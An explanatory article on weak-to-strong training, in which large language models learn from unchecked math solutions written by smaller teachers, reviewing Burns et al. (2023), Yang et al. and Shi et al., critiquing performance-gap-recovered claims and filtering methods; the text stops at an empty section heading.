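# Weak-to-strong training for mathematical reasoning and agent policies

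## What weak-to-strong training is and how success is measured

Weak-to-strong training is an attempt to improve a capable language model (the student) with solutions, judgements or records of actions from less capable models (the teachers). The idea has drawn interest because competent supervisors are expected to become scarce. Developers have mostly improved models with examples that people wrote or checked, or with problems that had known answers. Both methods need someone who can tell good answers from bad ones, and in mathematics that distinction is becoming difficult to make. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and acknowledged that some results may contain errors. Only about 42% of the main results came with a proof that a computer can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*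 (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day over a sign error.

People who cannot check a model's work can only give it the feedback of a weaker teacher. Researchers cannot yet study this situation directly, so they use a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one, the student, in place of the future system. They choose problems with known answers so that they can measure whether the student improves and whether it ends up better than its teacher. The same experiment works for agents, which are models that act over many steps, for instance by typing commands or clicking through web pages. Agents learn from trajectories, which are full records of an agent's actions and what it observed after each one. Most of the experiments on mathematics and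 agents from 2024 to 2026 used openly available models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These models are far less capable than the leading commercial systems of late 2026.

### The experiment of 2023

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained small "teacher" models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and then trained much larger "student" models on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large models on correct labels. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used for their pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) spanned seven orders of magnitude. The team tested the models on 22 language tasks with two possible labels each, chess puzzles that required naming the best move, and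 a task of predicting which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. Students almost always outperformed their teachers. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically closed about half the gap between the teacher's score and that of a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On the preference task, students usually closed about a tenth of the gap. The team then added a training term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's labels. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap closed on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

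A label is one choice from a short list, and with two options a blind guess is right half the time. Guessing gains very little in written solutions to mathematics problems, where each step builds on the ones before it, as Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*. As a hypothetical example, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, completes ten steps without a mistake about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 90% per step, the figure drops to about 35%.

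A faulty solution does more harm in training than a wrong label, because the student learns to reproduce the whole text. In an example from Yang and colleagues, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The small model wrote that John has 10 + 5 = 15 roommates, but the correct answer is 25. The solution reads fluently and the addition is right, but the model ignored the word "twice". The confidence term from the OpenAI experiment does not help here, because it needs a fixed set of labels and Yang and colleagues found no natural way to extend it to free text.

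### Training methods and problem sets

Three training methods recur in this work, and they differ in how much they need to know about the right answer.

Fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce example texts. It requires only the texts, so a developer can fine-tune a student on a teacher's solutions without knowing which are correct.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. This requires a judgement of which response is better, which can come from a model.

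In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This changes the model's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its next token (a word or piece of a word) or action. The standard method needs a reference answer for every problem, meaning a correct final answer taken from a dataset, not generated by a model. A reference solution is the full worked text that leads to such an answer.

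The mathematics experiments draw mainly on three sources of problems. GSM8K has about 8,500 primary-school word problems that take a few steps of basic arithmetic. MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in five levels of difficulty. Leading models have long scored close to the maximum on both, so these two sets are useful only for measuring smaller or older models. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a much harder contest of 15 questions. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The two papers from one year contain only 30 questions in total, so each question changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. A model that solves about half of them has a standard error of roughly nine points, which makes small differences between models on one year's AIME weak evidence that one is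 better.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarised each of their experiments in one number, which much of the later work has taken over. It combines three scores on the same test. The weak floor is the teacher's own score. The strong ceiling is the score of the student after training with reference solutions or reference answers. Between them, as a rule, lies the score of the student that learned from the teacher. The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance from floor to ceiling that this student covers:

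$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{weak floor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak floor}}$$

Suppose the teacher solves 40% of the test problems, and the student solves 60% after learning from the teacher or 80% after training on reference solutions instead. The student's 60% is 20 points above the teacher, and the 80% ceiling is 40 points above, so the performance gap recovered is 20/40, or 50%. The value is 0% if the student only matches its teacher, negative if it does worse, and more than 100% if it exceeds the ceiling.

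The ratio depends heavily on the choice of ceiling. If reinforcement learning with reference answers would have taken the same student to 90%, its score of 60% recovers only 20/50, or 40%, of the gap. The ratio is also unstable when the teacher's score is close to the ceiling. If the teacher scores 76 and the ceiling is 80, one more point on the test raises the student's ratio by 25 percentage points.

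More seriously, the formula leaves out the student's score before training. If the student that ended at 60% began at 20%, the teacher's material tripled its score. If it began at 65%, the training made it worse. The performance gap recovered is 50% in both cases. A claim that a student "surpassed" something therefore needs a closer look, because it can refer to three different comparisons.

The name "weak-to-strong" refers to the claim that the student beats its teacher. This can be true without showing that the training helped, because the large model may have outscored the small one before this training.

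**The student does better than it did before weak-to-strong training.** This comparison matters most to anyone who wants a better model, and a student that beats its teacher can still fail it. In the 2023 chess puzzle experiments, the models had seen many chess games in pre-training and could already solve some puzzles. Burns and colleagues report that students almost always beat their teachers across the study, but that some chess students with much weaker teachers ended up worse than the same-size model without weak-to-strong training.

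Yang and colleagues claim that their student beats the ceiling on the hardest two levels of MATH. This is evidence, first of all, that the ceiling was low. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling, intuitively, as "everything the strong model knows", but in practice it is the score from one particular recipe for training the strong model on correct solutions. A dataset may hold only one terse solution per problem, and a student can learn more from several solutions in different styles, even if a weak model wrote them and nobody checked them.

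### How a student can exceed its teacher

Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that the student already has most of the skill and the teacher's examples only bring it out. A model pre-trained on a lot of mathematics may be able to solve a problem but not do so when asked, because it continues the text in some other way. Examples from a weak teacher show it what kind of response the task calls for, and it can draw on what it learned in pre-training for the content.

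If that is right, the effect should depend on how much pre-training the student has had. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using hundreds of checkpoints from the open model families Pythia and OLMo. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at successive points in its pre-training. Students from early checkpoints failed to surpass their teachers, but with enough pre-training, students began to surpass them fairly abruptly.

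Yao and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why this should be so. In their simplified model, the correct output depends only on where an input lies along one direction in a space of very many dimensions, and learning the task means finding that direction. They assume a hard task, without any simple linear or quadratic trend to exploit. A student that starts from a random direction then fails even with correct labels. Pre-training places the student's starting direction near the true one. From there, at distance *d* from the truth, training on the teacher's labels pulls the student towards the truth with a strength of at least

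$$\mu d^2 - \varphi d$$

where μ reflects how steeply errors grow as the student moves away from the truth, and φ is an upper limit on the distortion that the teacher's bias introduces. The expression is positive as long as *d* is larger than φ/μ. The student therefore improves at first and then levels off, at a distance that depends on the teacher's bias. Within that distance the pull towards the truth is no longer guaranteed. A real language model that writes out a proof is a long way from this picture, so the checkpoints are probably the better evidence, but the account does explain why a pre-trained student can outdo a biased teacher without reaching its own ceiling.

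A related idea is that the two models are good at different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes this complementary knowledge to explain how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%. If the two models' successes are independent, then out of 100 questions both get 42 right, the student alone gets 18 and the teacher alone 28, so at least one of them is right on 88. A student that keeps its own successes and picks up some of the teacher's could therefore reach 75. If the student's 60 correct answers were all among the teacher's 70, combining the two could never give more than 70.

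A student can also outperform its teacher without any additional skill if the teacher's errors are scattered. Suppose a teacher answers a certain type of problem correctly 40% of the time, and a student copies the teacher's answer probabilities exactly but always gives the most likely answer on the test. If the teacher's wrong answers are spread evenly over twelve values, each comes up 5% of the time, so the most likely answer is the correct one and the student is always right. If the teacher makes the same mistake every time it is wrong, that wrong answer comes up 60% of the time, so the student is always wrong.

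| | Right answer | Commonest wrong answer | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread over twelve values | 40% | 5% | 100% |
| Always the same error | 40% | 60% | 0% |

The student answers correctly if the teacher gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If the teacher is right 40% of the time, this holds as long as its most common mistake makes up less than two thirds of all its mistakes. Even a teacher that is right only 10% of the time would be enough if its errors were spread evenly over twelve wrong answers, since each would then appear 7.5% of the time. The student improves on its teacher only because it gives its most likely answer; if it drew answers at random from the copied probabilities, it would also be right 40% of the time in the first example. The teacher could make the same gain by solving each problem many times and taking a majority vote.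 A fair test of whether the student has surpassed its teacher in this way would therefore compare it with both the teacher's single attempts and the teacher's majority vote.

Real errors can scatter or repeat. An arithmetic slip can produce almost any number, but a teacher that regularly overlooks the word "twice" will repeatedly answer 15 to the problem about John's roommates. The results of Burns and colleagues (2023) also suggest that some errors repeat. Their students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so the students must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them, and in trials with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were hard to imitate. One way to filter out mistakes without reference answers is to keep only solutions whose final answer the student also reaches by itself, as Yang and colleagues do, but this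 fails when both models make the same mistake. The distinction between scattered and repeated errors also applies to reinforcement learning when the program that assigns rewards is sometimes wrong.

### Which model was weaker, and where the correct answers came in

How much an experiment of this kind can show depends on whether the teacher was weaker than the student on the task before training, and on where in the process known correct answers were used.

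The word "weak" often refers to a model's size rather than its skill at the task. In the standard design, researchers first train the teacher on correct labels or reference solutions, and the student gets no such help. A small specialist can then outscore a large generalist, as in the example of the 70% teacher and the 60% student. Such an experiment can still be valuable, since the student may end up above both starting scores, but it is weaker evidence about a future in which people supervise systems that are better than they are at the task. To judge a result, a reader needs the teacher's score and the student's score before training, on the same test.

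Correct answers can enter weak-to-strong training at several points, some of them easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues split their training problems into two halves, trained the teacher on the reference solutions of one half, and gave the student only the questions from the other, so reference answers entered only through the teacher's training. In other designs, a program uses reference answers to discard wrong solutions or assign rewards, so the teacher supplies less of the supervision than it may seem to.

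Even the choice of when to stop training can leak information from the correct labels. Burns and colleagues tried stopping when the student scored best against those labels. On the language tasks, this raised the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. They called it cheating and did not count it as a valid method, since nobody could do it on a problem whose answer is unknown. They also acknowledged that they had checked their methods against correct labels many times during development. As a safeguard, they had set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

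None of these precautions can rule out correct answers that come from pre-training, because the pre-training text contains many problems that people have solved and explained, probably including some close to the test questions. Burns and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of their analogy. They note that a student may find it easy to produce human-level answers because it has read so many of them, while a system that has to go beyond what people have written would have no such texts to draw on.

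## A 70B model trained on unchecked solutions from 2B and 7B models

Yang and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training on written mathematics, which they say nobody had done before. Their student was the base version of Llama2-70b, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained further to act as an assistant. In separate experiments, they used three much smaller models as teachers: Google's Gemma-2b, Meta's Llama2-7b, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7b.

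Each teacher learned from reference solutions to one half of the training problems and then wrote solutions to the student's half. Each half held 6,000 problems for MATH and 7,000 for GSM8K, which the team had supplemented with similar problems from another collection. The team tested the models on 1,319 other GSM8K problems and 500 from MATH.

The simplest way to use a teacher's solutions is to fine-tune the student on all of them, right or wrong. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, the student scored 29.04% on the GSM8K test, compared with Gemma's 25.17%. Fine-tuning the student on reference solutions to its half of the training problems gave the strong ceiling, 71.95%. Naive fine-tuning on Gemma's solutions therefore recovered only 8% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

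### What four examples in the prompt achieve

The team also tested the student without training it. They placed four of Gemma's solutions, chosen at random and not checked, in the prompt before each test question. The student scored 56.48%, which is more than twice its teacher's score and 67% of the way from the weak floor to the strong ceiling.

Four examples from a model that is usually wrong cannot have taught the student much mathematics. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, reports a GSM8K score of 56.8% for the 70B version, so Gemma's examples brought the student to a level it was already known to reach. Meta's table doesn't list the number of examples in the prompt, but *GSM-Plus* (2024) reports that several open base models, including Llama 2, matched their published GSM8K scores with eight worked examples, so published scores for base models probably reflect similar prompts.

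Without examples, the same model scored 12.36% when given only the question and 18.35% when the prompt also included "Let's think step by step".

An earlier experiment helps to explain why flawed examples work. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, gave a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model GSM8K examples of varying quality. The model scored 15.4% when the examples contained only questions and answers, and 48.5% when they also contained correct reasoning. The researchers then rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer made sense. One problem asks how many chocolates are left after two sisters, who have 32 and 42, eat 35. The rewritten solution subtracts 32 from 42 instead of adding them, then uses a number that appears nowhere in the problem to reach the correct answer, 39. With examples like this the model still scored 39.5%, and when its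 answers were right, its own reasoning was almost always sound. Like Burns and colleagues, Wang and colleagues suggest that examples mainly bring out an ability the model already has from pre-training, in this case by showing what form the output should take. However, the score fell to 11.0% when neither the numbers nor the wording of the reasoning had anything to do with the question.

Quality still matters somewhat, since the nonsensical reasoning lowered the model's score by nine points. Yang and colleagues' student was also sensitive to quality, scoring 64.06% instead of 56.48% when prompted with another, carefully selected set of four examples. They treat how to select good examples as outside the paper's scope.

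The teachers were weaker than the student only when the student was given examples. Without them, it scored below all three teachers on GSM8K. With them, it scored far above Gemma-2b (25.17%) and Llama2-7b (33.81%), and two points above Mistral-7b (59.51%). The prompted score is the fairer baseline, because anyone with the student model could get it by adding four examples to the prompt. A training method has to improve on that score to be worth using.

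### Stage I: keeping the solutions on which both models agree

Yang and colleagues propose a two-stage method. Stage I aims to find solutions that are probably correct, without using reference answers. The teacher writes a solution to every question, and the student does the same with four of the teacher's solutions in its prompt. The team keeps only the questions on which the two final answers match.

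Agreement is informative because a problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose the teacher solves 25 out of 100 problems and the student 56, and their successes are independent. Both are then right on 14 problems and both wrong on 33. If they give the same wrong answer on one in sixteen of those 33, about two wrong answers pass the filter along with the 14 right ones, so about 88% of the answers it keeps are correct. The actual figures were 88% for Gemma-2b, 90% for Llama2-7b and 92% for Mistral-7b. The match for Gemma-2b is partly luck, because both models tend to solve the easy problems, so their successes are not independent.

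The team had GPT-4o check up to 1,000 solutions from each set step by step. It found about 73% of those from Gemma's filtered set free of errors, so a good number of the solutions in that set reached the right answer through a wrong step.

The filter also limits what the student can learn. A question passes only if the student, with examples in its prompt, has already given the same answer as the teacher, so Stage I never trains the student on an answer it could not produce beforehand. Stage I can still make the student more reliable, and it removes the need for examples in the prompt.

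Each question on which the teacher and student agreed has two solutions, one from each model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the student, one on the teacher's solutions, one on the student's own, and one on both. In a second round, the first two versions answered all the questions again, this time without examples, and the team again kept the answers that matched and fine-tuned three versions on them. The 70B model wrote all the training text in this round, although half of it came from the version trained on the teacher's solutions. The GSM8K scores with Gemma-2b as the teacher were as follows.

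| Source of the training solutions | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 42.91% | 45.03% |
| Student | 59.21% | 60.12% |
| Both | 53.22% | 56.03% |

In the first round, the teacher's and student's training sets covered the same questions with the same final answers, and GPT-4o found their steps almost equally sound (73.1% and 73.8% without errors). Yet the student did 16 points better when trained on its own solutions than on the teacher's. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write itself. Something in Gemma's writing evidently held the student back. Even when the team used reference answers to select only Gemma's correct solutions, which an actual user of the method could not do, the student reached just 46.40%, ten points below its score with examples in the prompt.

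The best version in Stage I thus learned from solutions that the 70B model had written. Gemma contributed the four examples and half of the agreement test. Yang and colleagues also trained the student on all of its own prompted solutions without any filter, so it is possible to measure what the agreement test added:

| Teacher | Student's solutions, unfiltered | After the agreement test | After a test with reference answers |
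|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 58.61% | 59.21% | 63.86% |
| Llama2-7b | 59.14% | 61.71% | 64.29% |
| Mistral-7b | 62.32% | 65.43% | 66.64% |

With Gemma as the teacher, the test improved the score by 0.6 points, or eight questions out of 1,319, which could easily be due to chance. With the better teachers, it added about three points. A teacher that is right only a quarter of the time seems of little use for checking a student that is right more than half the time, because it rejects most of the student's correct solutions along with the wrong ones.

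Yang and colleagues report a gain of 26.99 points for Stage I, from 29.04% for the naively fine-tuned student to 56.03% for the second-round student that learned from both sources. But naive fine-tuning had lowered the student's score far below the 56.48% it reached with prompting. Compared with that prompted score, the second-round student is half a point worse, and the best version of Stage I is 3.6 points better.

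### Stage II: learning from the teacher's mistakes

Yang and colleagues chose the student trained on both sources for Stage II because it produced more varied solutions, although it did not have the best score. Preference optimization needs pairs of a better and a worse solution, which a model cannot produce if it always writes the same one. When the chosen student attempted each test question ten times, at least one attempt was right on 85.14% of the questions, compared with 80.14% for the student trained only on its own solutions. With Llama2-7b as teacher, the student trained only on its own solutions wrote ten nearly identical solutions to 37% of the questions, compared with 8% for the student trained on both sources.

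Stage II has no reference answers either, so the method treats the student's most frequent answer as correct. The student solves each training question ten times, and the team discards the question if fewer than six attempts reach the same final answer. If the teacher's answer matches the student's majority answer, the teacher's solution becomes the preferred one of a pair, and a student solution with a different answer becomes the rejected one. If the answers differ, the teacher's solution is rejected and one of the student's majority solutions is preferred.

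In the problem about John's roommates, where the teacher answered 15, some of the student's correct solutions doubled Bob's 10 roommates and added five, while others substituted 10 for x in 2x + 5. If at least six of the ten attempts gave 25, the teacher's solution became the rejected half of a pair and one of the student's became the preferred half. Training on this pair makes the student less likely to skip the word "twice", so a wrong solution that would have done harm in ordinary fine-tuning is useful here.

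Yang and colleagues used two preference optimization methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains only on the comparison within each pair, while ORPO adds ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred solution. On GSM8K, both methods improved the student with each of the three teachers.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Naive fine-tuning | Prompting alone | Best of Stage I | Stage II, DPO | Stage II, ORPO |
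|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.17% | 29.04% | 56.48% | 60.12% | 64.52% | 63.91% |
| Llama2-7b | 33.81% | 42.38% | 59.06% | 63.76% | 66.19% | 68.16% |
| Mistral-7b | 59.51% | 61.33% | 61.56% | 68.39% | 70.96% | 72.18% |

After Stage II, the better of the two methods put the student 8 to 11 points above its prompted score, a difference very unlikely to be chance on a test of 1,319 questions. This is the paper's best evidence that the whole procedure improves the student, and only the teacher's training required reference solutions. However, the size of the improvement depends on which prompt is used for comparison. With carefully selected examples from Gemma in its prompt, the student scored 64.06% without any training, only half a point less than after both stages of training with the same teacher.

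The gain from Stage II seems to depend on the teacher's solutions, and not only on training the student towards its own majority answers. Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama2-7b as the teacher. When each preference pair included a solution from the teacher, DPO raised the student's score from 62.62% to 66.19%. When they built the pairs entirely from the student's own solutions, preferring one with the majority answer to one with a different answer, the score barely changed, at 62.40%. Their explanation is that the student already ranks its frequent answers above its rare ones, so it learns nothing new from pairs of its own solutions. The teacher's mistakes are at least different from the student's. This was one experiment with one teacher, but it is the clearest sign in the paper that a weak model's text can add something the student could not supply.

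### Failures on MATH

On the MATH test, naive fine-tuning with Gemma-2b as the teacher produced a student that scored 10.0%, below Gemma-2b's 11.6%. The gap is eight problems out of 500 and could be chance, but the student also scored below the 12.6% it had reached with prompting. The strong ceiling was 17.8%.

The agreement test also works less well when both models are usually wrong. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a teacher that solves 12 of 100 problems and a student that solves 13 are both right on fewer than two and both wrong on about 77. If they give the same wrong answer on one in sixteen of those 77, nearly five wrong answers pass the filter, and only about a quarter of the answers it keeps are correct. In the experiment with Llama2-7b, 46% of the answers that passed were correct, which is better than in this example, but the student still learned from more wrong answers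 than right ones.

The filter kept only 448 of 6,000 questions with Gemma-2b and 584 with Mistral-7b. Yang and colleagues found this too little to train on, so they added randomly chosen solutions on which the two models had disagreed, up to 1,000 for Gemma and 2,000 for Mistral. Only about 31% and 25% of the answers in the enlarged sets were correct. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) starts from the same training questions, but has the student discard solutions it is uncertain about and answer the difficult questions again.

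Despite the poor data, Stage I improved the students somewhat. Students trained on both sources scored 14.0% to 14.8%, compared with 11.4% to 12.6% for prompting. Meta had reported 13.5% for the untrained model, so part of this gain may only make up for weak prompts.

In Stage II, the two preference methods had opposite effects:

| Teacher | After Stage I | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 14.0% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
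| Gemma-2b | 14.2% | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| Mistral-7b | 14.8% | 13.4% | 17.0% |

DPO lowered the scores by 1.4 to 2.6 points, and ORPO raised them by 1 to 2.2 points (5 to 11 problems). Each difference is small enough to be chance, though each method's effect had the same direction for all three teachers. Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to DPO's objective, which other researchers had already found to cause trouble on MATH. The objective depends only on how likely the preferred solution is relative to the rejected one. Training can therefore satisfy it by making both solutions less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further, and the model may lose some of its ability to write good solutions in the process. ORPO's fine-tuning term counters this by raising the probability of the preferred solution. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it, and the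 majority answers of a student that gets six problems out of seven wrong are in any case a poor guide to which solutions are correct.

Known answers also influenced the MATH experiments. The team ran one round of Stage I instead of two because checking against reference answers showed that the filtered solutions were often wrong. They also used the teachers' scores to decide how many extra solutions to add. For ORPO, they tried three weights for the preference term, and the paper describes no separate set of problems for choosing between them. If they chose by test score, the reported gains are somewhat too high. No reference answers entered the student's training data through these choices, but someone working on problems without known answers would have had to make the same choices without that information.

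### The claim to beat the strong ceiling

After training with ORPO, the student reportedly outperformed the strong ceiling on level 4 and 5 MATH problems. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that a model can learn from incorrect solutions. The result would be striking if it holds, because the student saw only unchecked solutions while the ceiling model learned from correct ones.

The two levels make up 262 of the 500 test problems, and the team charts the scores without giving the numbers. Over the whole test, the student remained below the ceiling with every teacher, at 75, 80 and 85 correct answers compared with 89, so any lead on the hard problems must have come with a larger deficit on the easier ones. Such a lead would also be based on few correct answers. If the ceiling model solved 10% of the hard problems, for example, it solved about 26, with a standard error of about five,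 so a lead of a few problems would mean little.

The comparison also favored the student, which went through Stage I and then preference optimization, while the ceiling model had a single round of fine-tuning on reference solutions. The team would have needed to put the ceiling model through preference optimization as well to test whether incorrect solutions caused the difference. The ceiling model could also solve more problems than its single answers showed. Given ten attempts per problem, it solved 43.4% of the MATH test at least once, while none of the Stage I students exceeded 39.6%.

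A ceiling of 17.8% is also very low by later standards. On the same 500 problems, *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) reports 62.6% for Llama-3.1 70B, a later Meta model of the same size, and 74.0% for Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, a small model specialised for mathematics.

On GSM8K, the student taught by Mistral-7b also passed the ceiling, scoring 72.18% compared with 71.95%. The difference is three questions, so it is fair to say that the student matched the ceiling. This is a good result, but the teacher already scored 59.51%.

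### A harder test with newer models

In preliminary tests on GSM8K and MATH, Yang and colleagues found that a newer student, Llama3-70b, already reached most of its potential with examples in the prompt. Further training added little or made it worse, whereas Llama2-70b had improved on both datasets.

They instead used OlympicArena, a collection of olympiad problems from several subjects, with 6,020 questions without solutions for training and 313 with known answers for testing. The teacher was Llama3-8b-instruct, a smaller model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They did not train it further, so this is the only experiment in the paper where they gave the teacher no reference solutions.

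| Model | Score | Correct answers out of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 11.82% | 37 |
| Student, prompted with four of the teacher's solutions | 8.63% | 27 |
| Student, naive fine-tuning | 12.46% | 39 |
| Student, best of Stage I | 13.10% | 41 |
| Student, after Stage II | 15.65% | 49 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the improvement over naive fine-tuning, from 12.46% to 15.65%. The difference is ten questions, or 3.2 points, which is only slightly more than its standard error of about 2.8 points. A test on 313 different problems could easily have produced a much smaller gap, or none.

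The student's gain over its own prompted score is more convincing, at 22 questions, or seven points with a standard error of about 2.6. But even with examples in its prompt, the student started out behind its teacher, so it was the "strong" model only in size. Part of what it learned may have been to respond to problems the way an instruction-trained model does, which its teacher could already do and a base model could not.

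## Letting the student discard doubtful solutions and re-answer hard questions

Yang and colleagues' agreement filter left them too few MATH questions to train on. Junhao Shi and colleagues use a different filter in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* and then recover some of the discarded questions by letting the partly trained student answer them.

Overfitting here means that the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its method. Early in training, a student mostly picks up what the solutions have in common, such as the layout and the habit of working in steps. As it keeps training on the same texts, it reproduces each one more closely, including the wrong steps. The best evidence that training time matters comes from Burns and colleagues, whose students did better when training stopped early. Shi and colleagues trained every student for two passes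 over the data and report no intermediate scores, so their results support only the narrower claim that students do better when the training data contain fewer errors.

The teacher's errors do the most harm when the student trains only on final answers. When the team trained a student this way on GSM8K questions, the student scored 13.6%, below its teacher's 14.6%. With written-out solutions, the student scored 75.2% and the teacher 74.8%. A written-out solution usually contains some correct steps even when its final answer is wrong.

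### The two stages

The teachers were Llama 3 8B Instruct and DeepSeek 7B Chat, and the students were the much larger base models Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 67B. Both teachers had already been trained as assistants, so Shi and colleagues needed no reference solutions to prepare them.

In Stage I, the teacher answers each question ten times, with some randomness. The most frequent final answer becomes the teacher's answer, and its share of the ten attempts is the confidence. If eight of ten solutions end in 25, the confidence is 80%. The team keeps the questions whose confidence reaches a threshold and fine-tunes the student on the teacher's solutions to them. This filter uses only the teacher's answers, so unlike Yang and colleagues' filter, it can keep an answer that the student would not have found.

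A stricter threshold gives more accurate answers, but it leaves few of the hard questions the student most needs to practise, because the teacher answers those inconsistently. On MATH's five-level scale, the average difficulty of the Llama 3 training questions was 3.48 before filtering and 2.66 when the team required all ten answers to agree. Counting and probability also fell from 10.8% of the questions to 4.3%.

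Stage II therefore returns to the discarded questions. The Stage I student answers each one several times, and the team again keeps only the answers that reach a confidence threshold. They add these to the Stage I data and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original student on the combined set. The filter is also important at this stage, since in a test with Llama 3 on GSM8K, adding all the student's new answers without filtering never raised the score and lowered it by up to 1.2 points.

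### Results on GSM8K and MATH

| Student and test | Teacher (floor) | Naive fine-tuning | Stage I | Stage II | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 19.6% |

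The ceilings come from fine-tuning on reference solutions. Stage I accounts for most of the improvement, adding 4.4 to 8.7 points to naive fine-tuning. Stage II adds 0.6 to 1.8 points, and its gain on the MATH test is three or four problems out of 500.

In three of the four cases the student ended above the ceiling, and Shi and colleagues report a performance gap recovered of up to 127%. The margins are small. On GSM8K, the Llama teacher is only 5.6 points below the ceiling, so beating the ceiling by 15 questions raises the performance gap recovered from 100% to 120%. When the team also tested the DeepSeek models on 5,000 MATH problems, the student that had scored 21.8% on the smaller test scored 20.9%, about level with the ceiling's 20.1%.

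The scores in the table also come from the combination of thresholds that did best on the test questions. The team tried several thresholds for each stage and describes no separate set of problems for choosing among them, so the reference answers influenced the results through the choice of threshold. The effect was large. For Llama 3 on MATH, a Stage I threshold of 70% gave a score of 34.4%, but a threshold of 100% gave 22.6%, which is below the teacher. For DeepSeek on MATH, the best threshold was 30%, and a threshold of 70% gave 16.4%, slightly worse than no filter.

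Stage II looks less reliable when all the combinations are counted. It raised the score in 40 of the 60 combinations the paper lists and lowered it in 20. With Llama 3, all 16 combinations on GSM8K improved on Stage I, but 11 of 15 on MATH made the student worse. The conclusion that Stage II helps at every Stage I threshold holds only if someone picks the best second threshold each time, which a developer without reference answers could not do.

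The paper does not report the students' scores before training, so it is hard to tell whether the whole procedure works better than a good prompt. In Yang and colleagues' tests, prompting alone brought Llama3-70b close to its best performance, so some of the 5 to 7 points that Stage I adds for Llama 3 may come from recovering performance that naive fine-tuning had lost.

### Ten questions

A made-up case with ten questions and a threshold of 70% in both stages shows which errors get through.

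| Question | Teacher's ten answers | Stage I | Student's ten answers | Final training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right eight or nine times | Keep | | Right answer |
| 5 | Same wrong answer eight times | Keep | | Wrong answer |
| 6 and 7 | Right four times, otherwise scattered | Discard | Right eight times | Right answer |
| 8 | Scattered | Discard | Same wrong answer nine times | Wrong answer |
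| 9 and 10 | Scattered | Discard | Scattered | Left out |

Stage I keeps five questions, four of them with the right answer. Stage II adds three more, two of them with the right answer. The final set of eight questions is slightly less accurate than the Stage I data (75% correct versus 80%), but it includes three questions that were too hard for the teacher.

The two wrong answers remain for different reasons. On question 5, the teacher overlooks the same word nearly every time, as in the problem about John's roommates. Because the question was never discarded, the student never re-answers it. On question 8, the student made the mistake itself. A threshold of 90% would remove question 5 and the questions among the first four that the teacher answered correctly only eight times, but it would not remove question 8.

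For questions like these, the filter is worse than no filter, because repeated attempts only show which answer the model usually gives. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time. With ten attempts and a threshold of 70%, the wrong answer passes about 65% of the time and the right one about 1% of the time, so more than 98% of the answers that pass are wrong. If the student trains on its own answers, it becomes more certain of the mistake, and another round would make the mistake still harder to remove. Shi and colleagues ran a third round with DeepSeek, which gained another 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH, so consistent errors had not yet cancelled the benefit there.

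Making models larger may not solve this problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models make far fewer errors that vary between attempts, but just as many or even more errors that they repeat. The four kinds of error detection it tested all struggled with repeated errors. These errors often differ from one model to another, and a detector that also used a second model's internal state did much better. This is a point in favour of Yang and colleagues' filter, in which the student could veto the teacher's answer to question 5.

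### Why re-answering leaves an error that more data cannot remove

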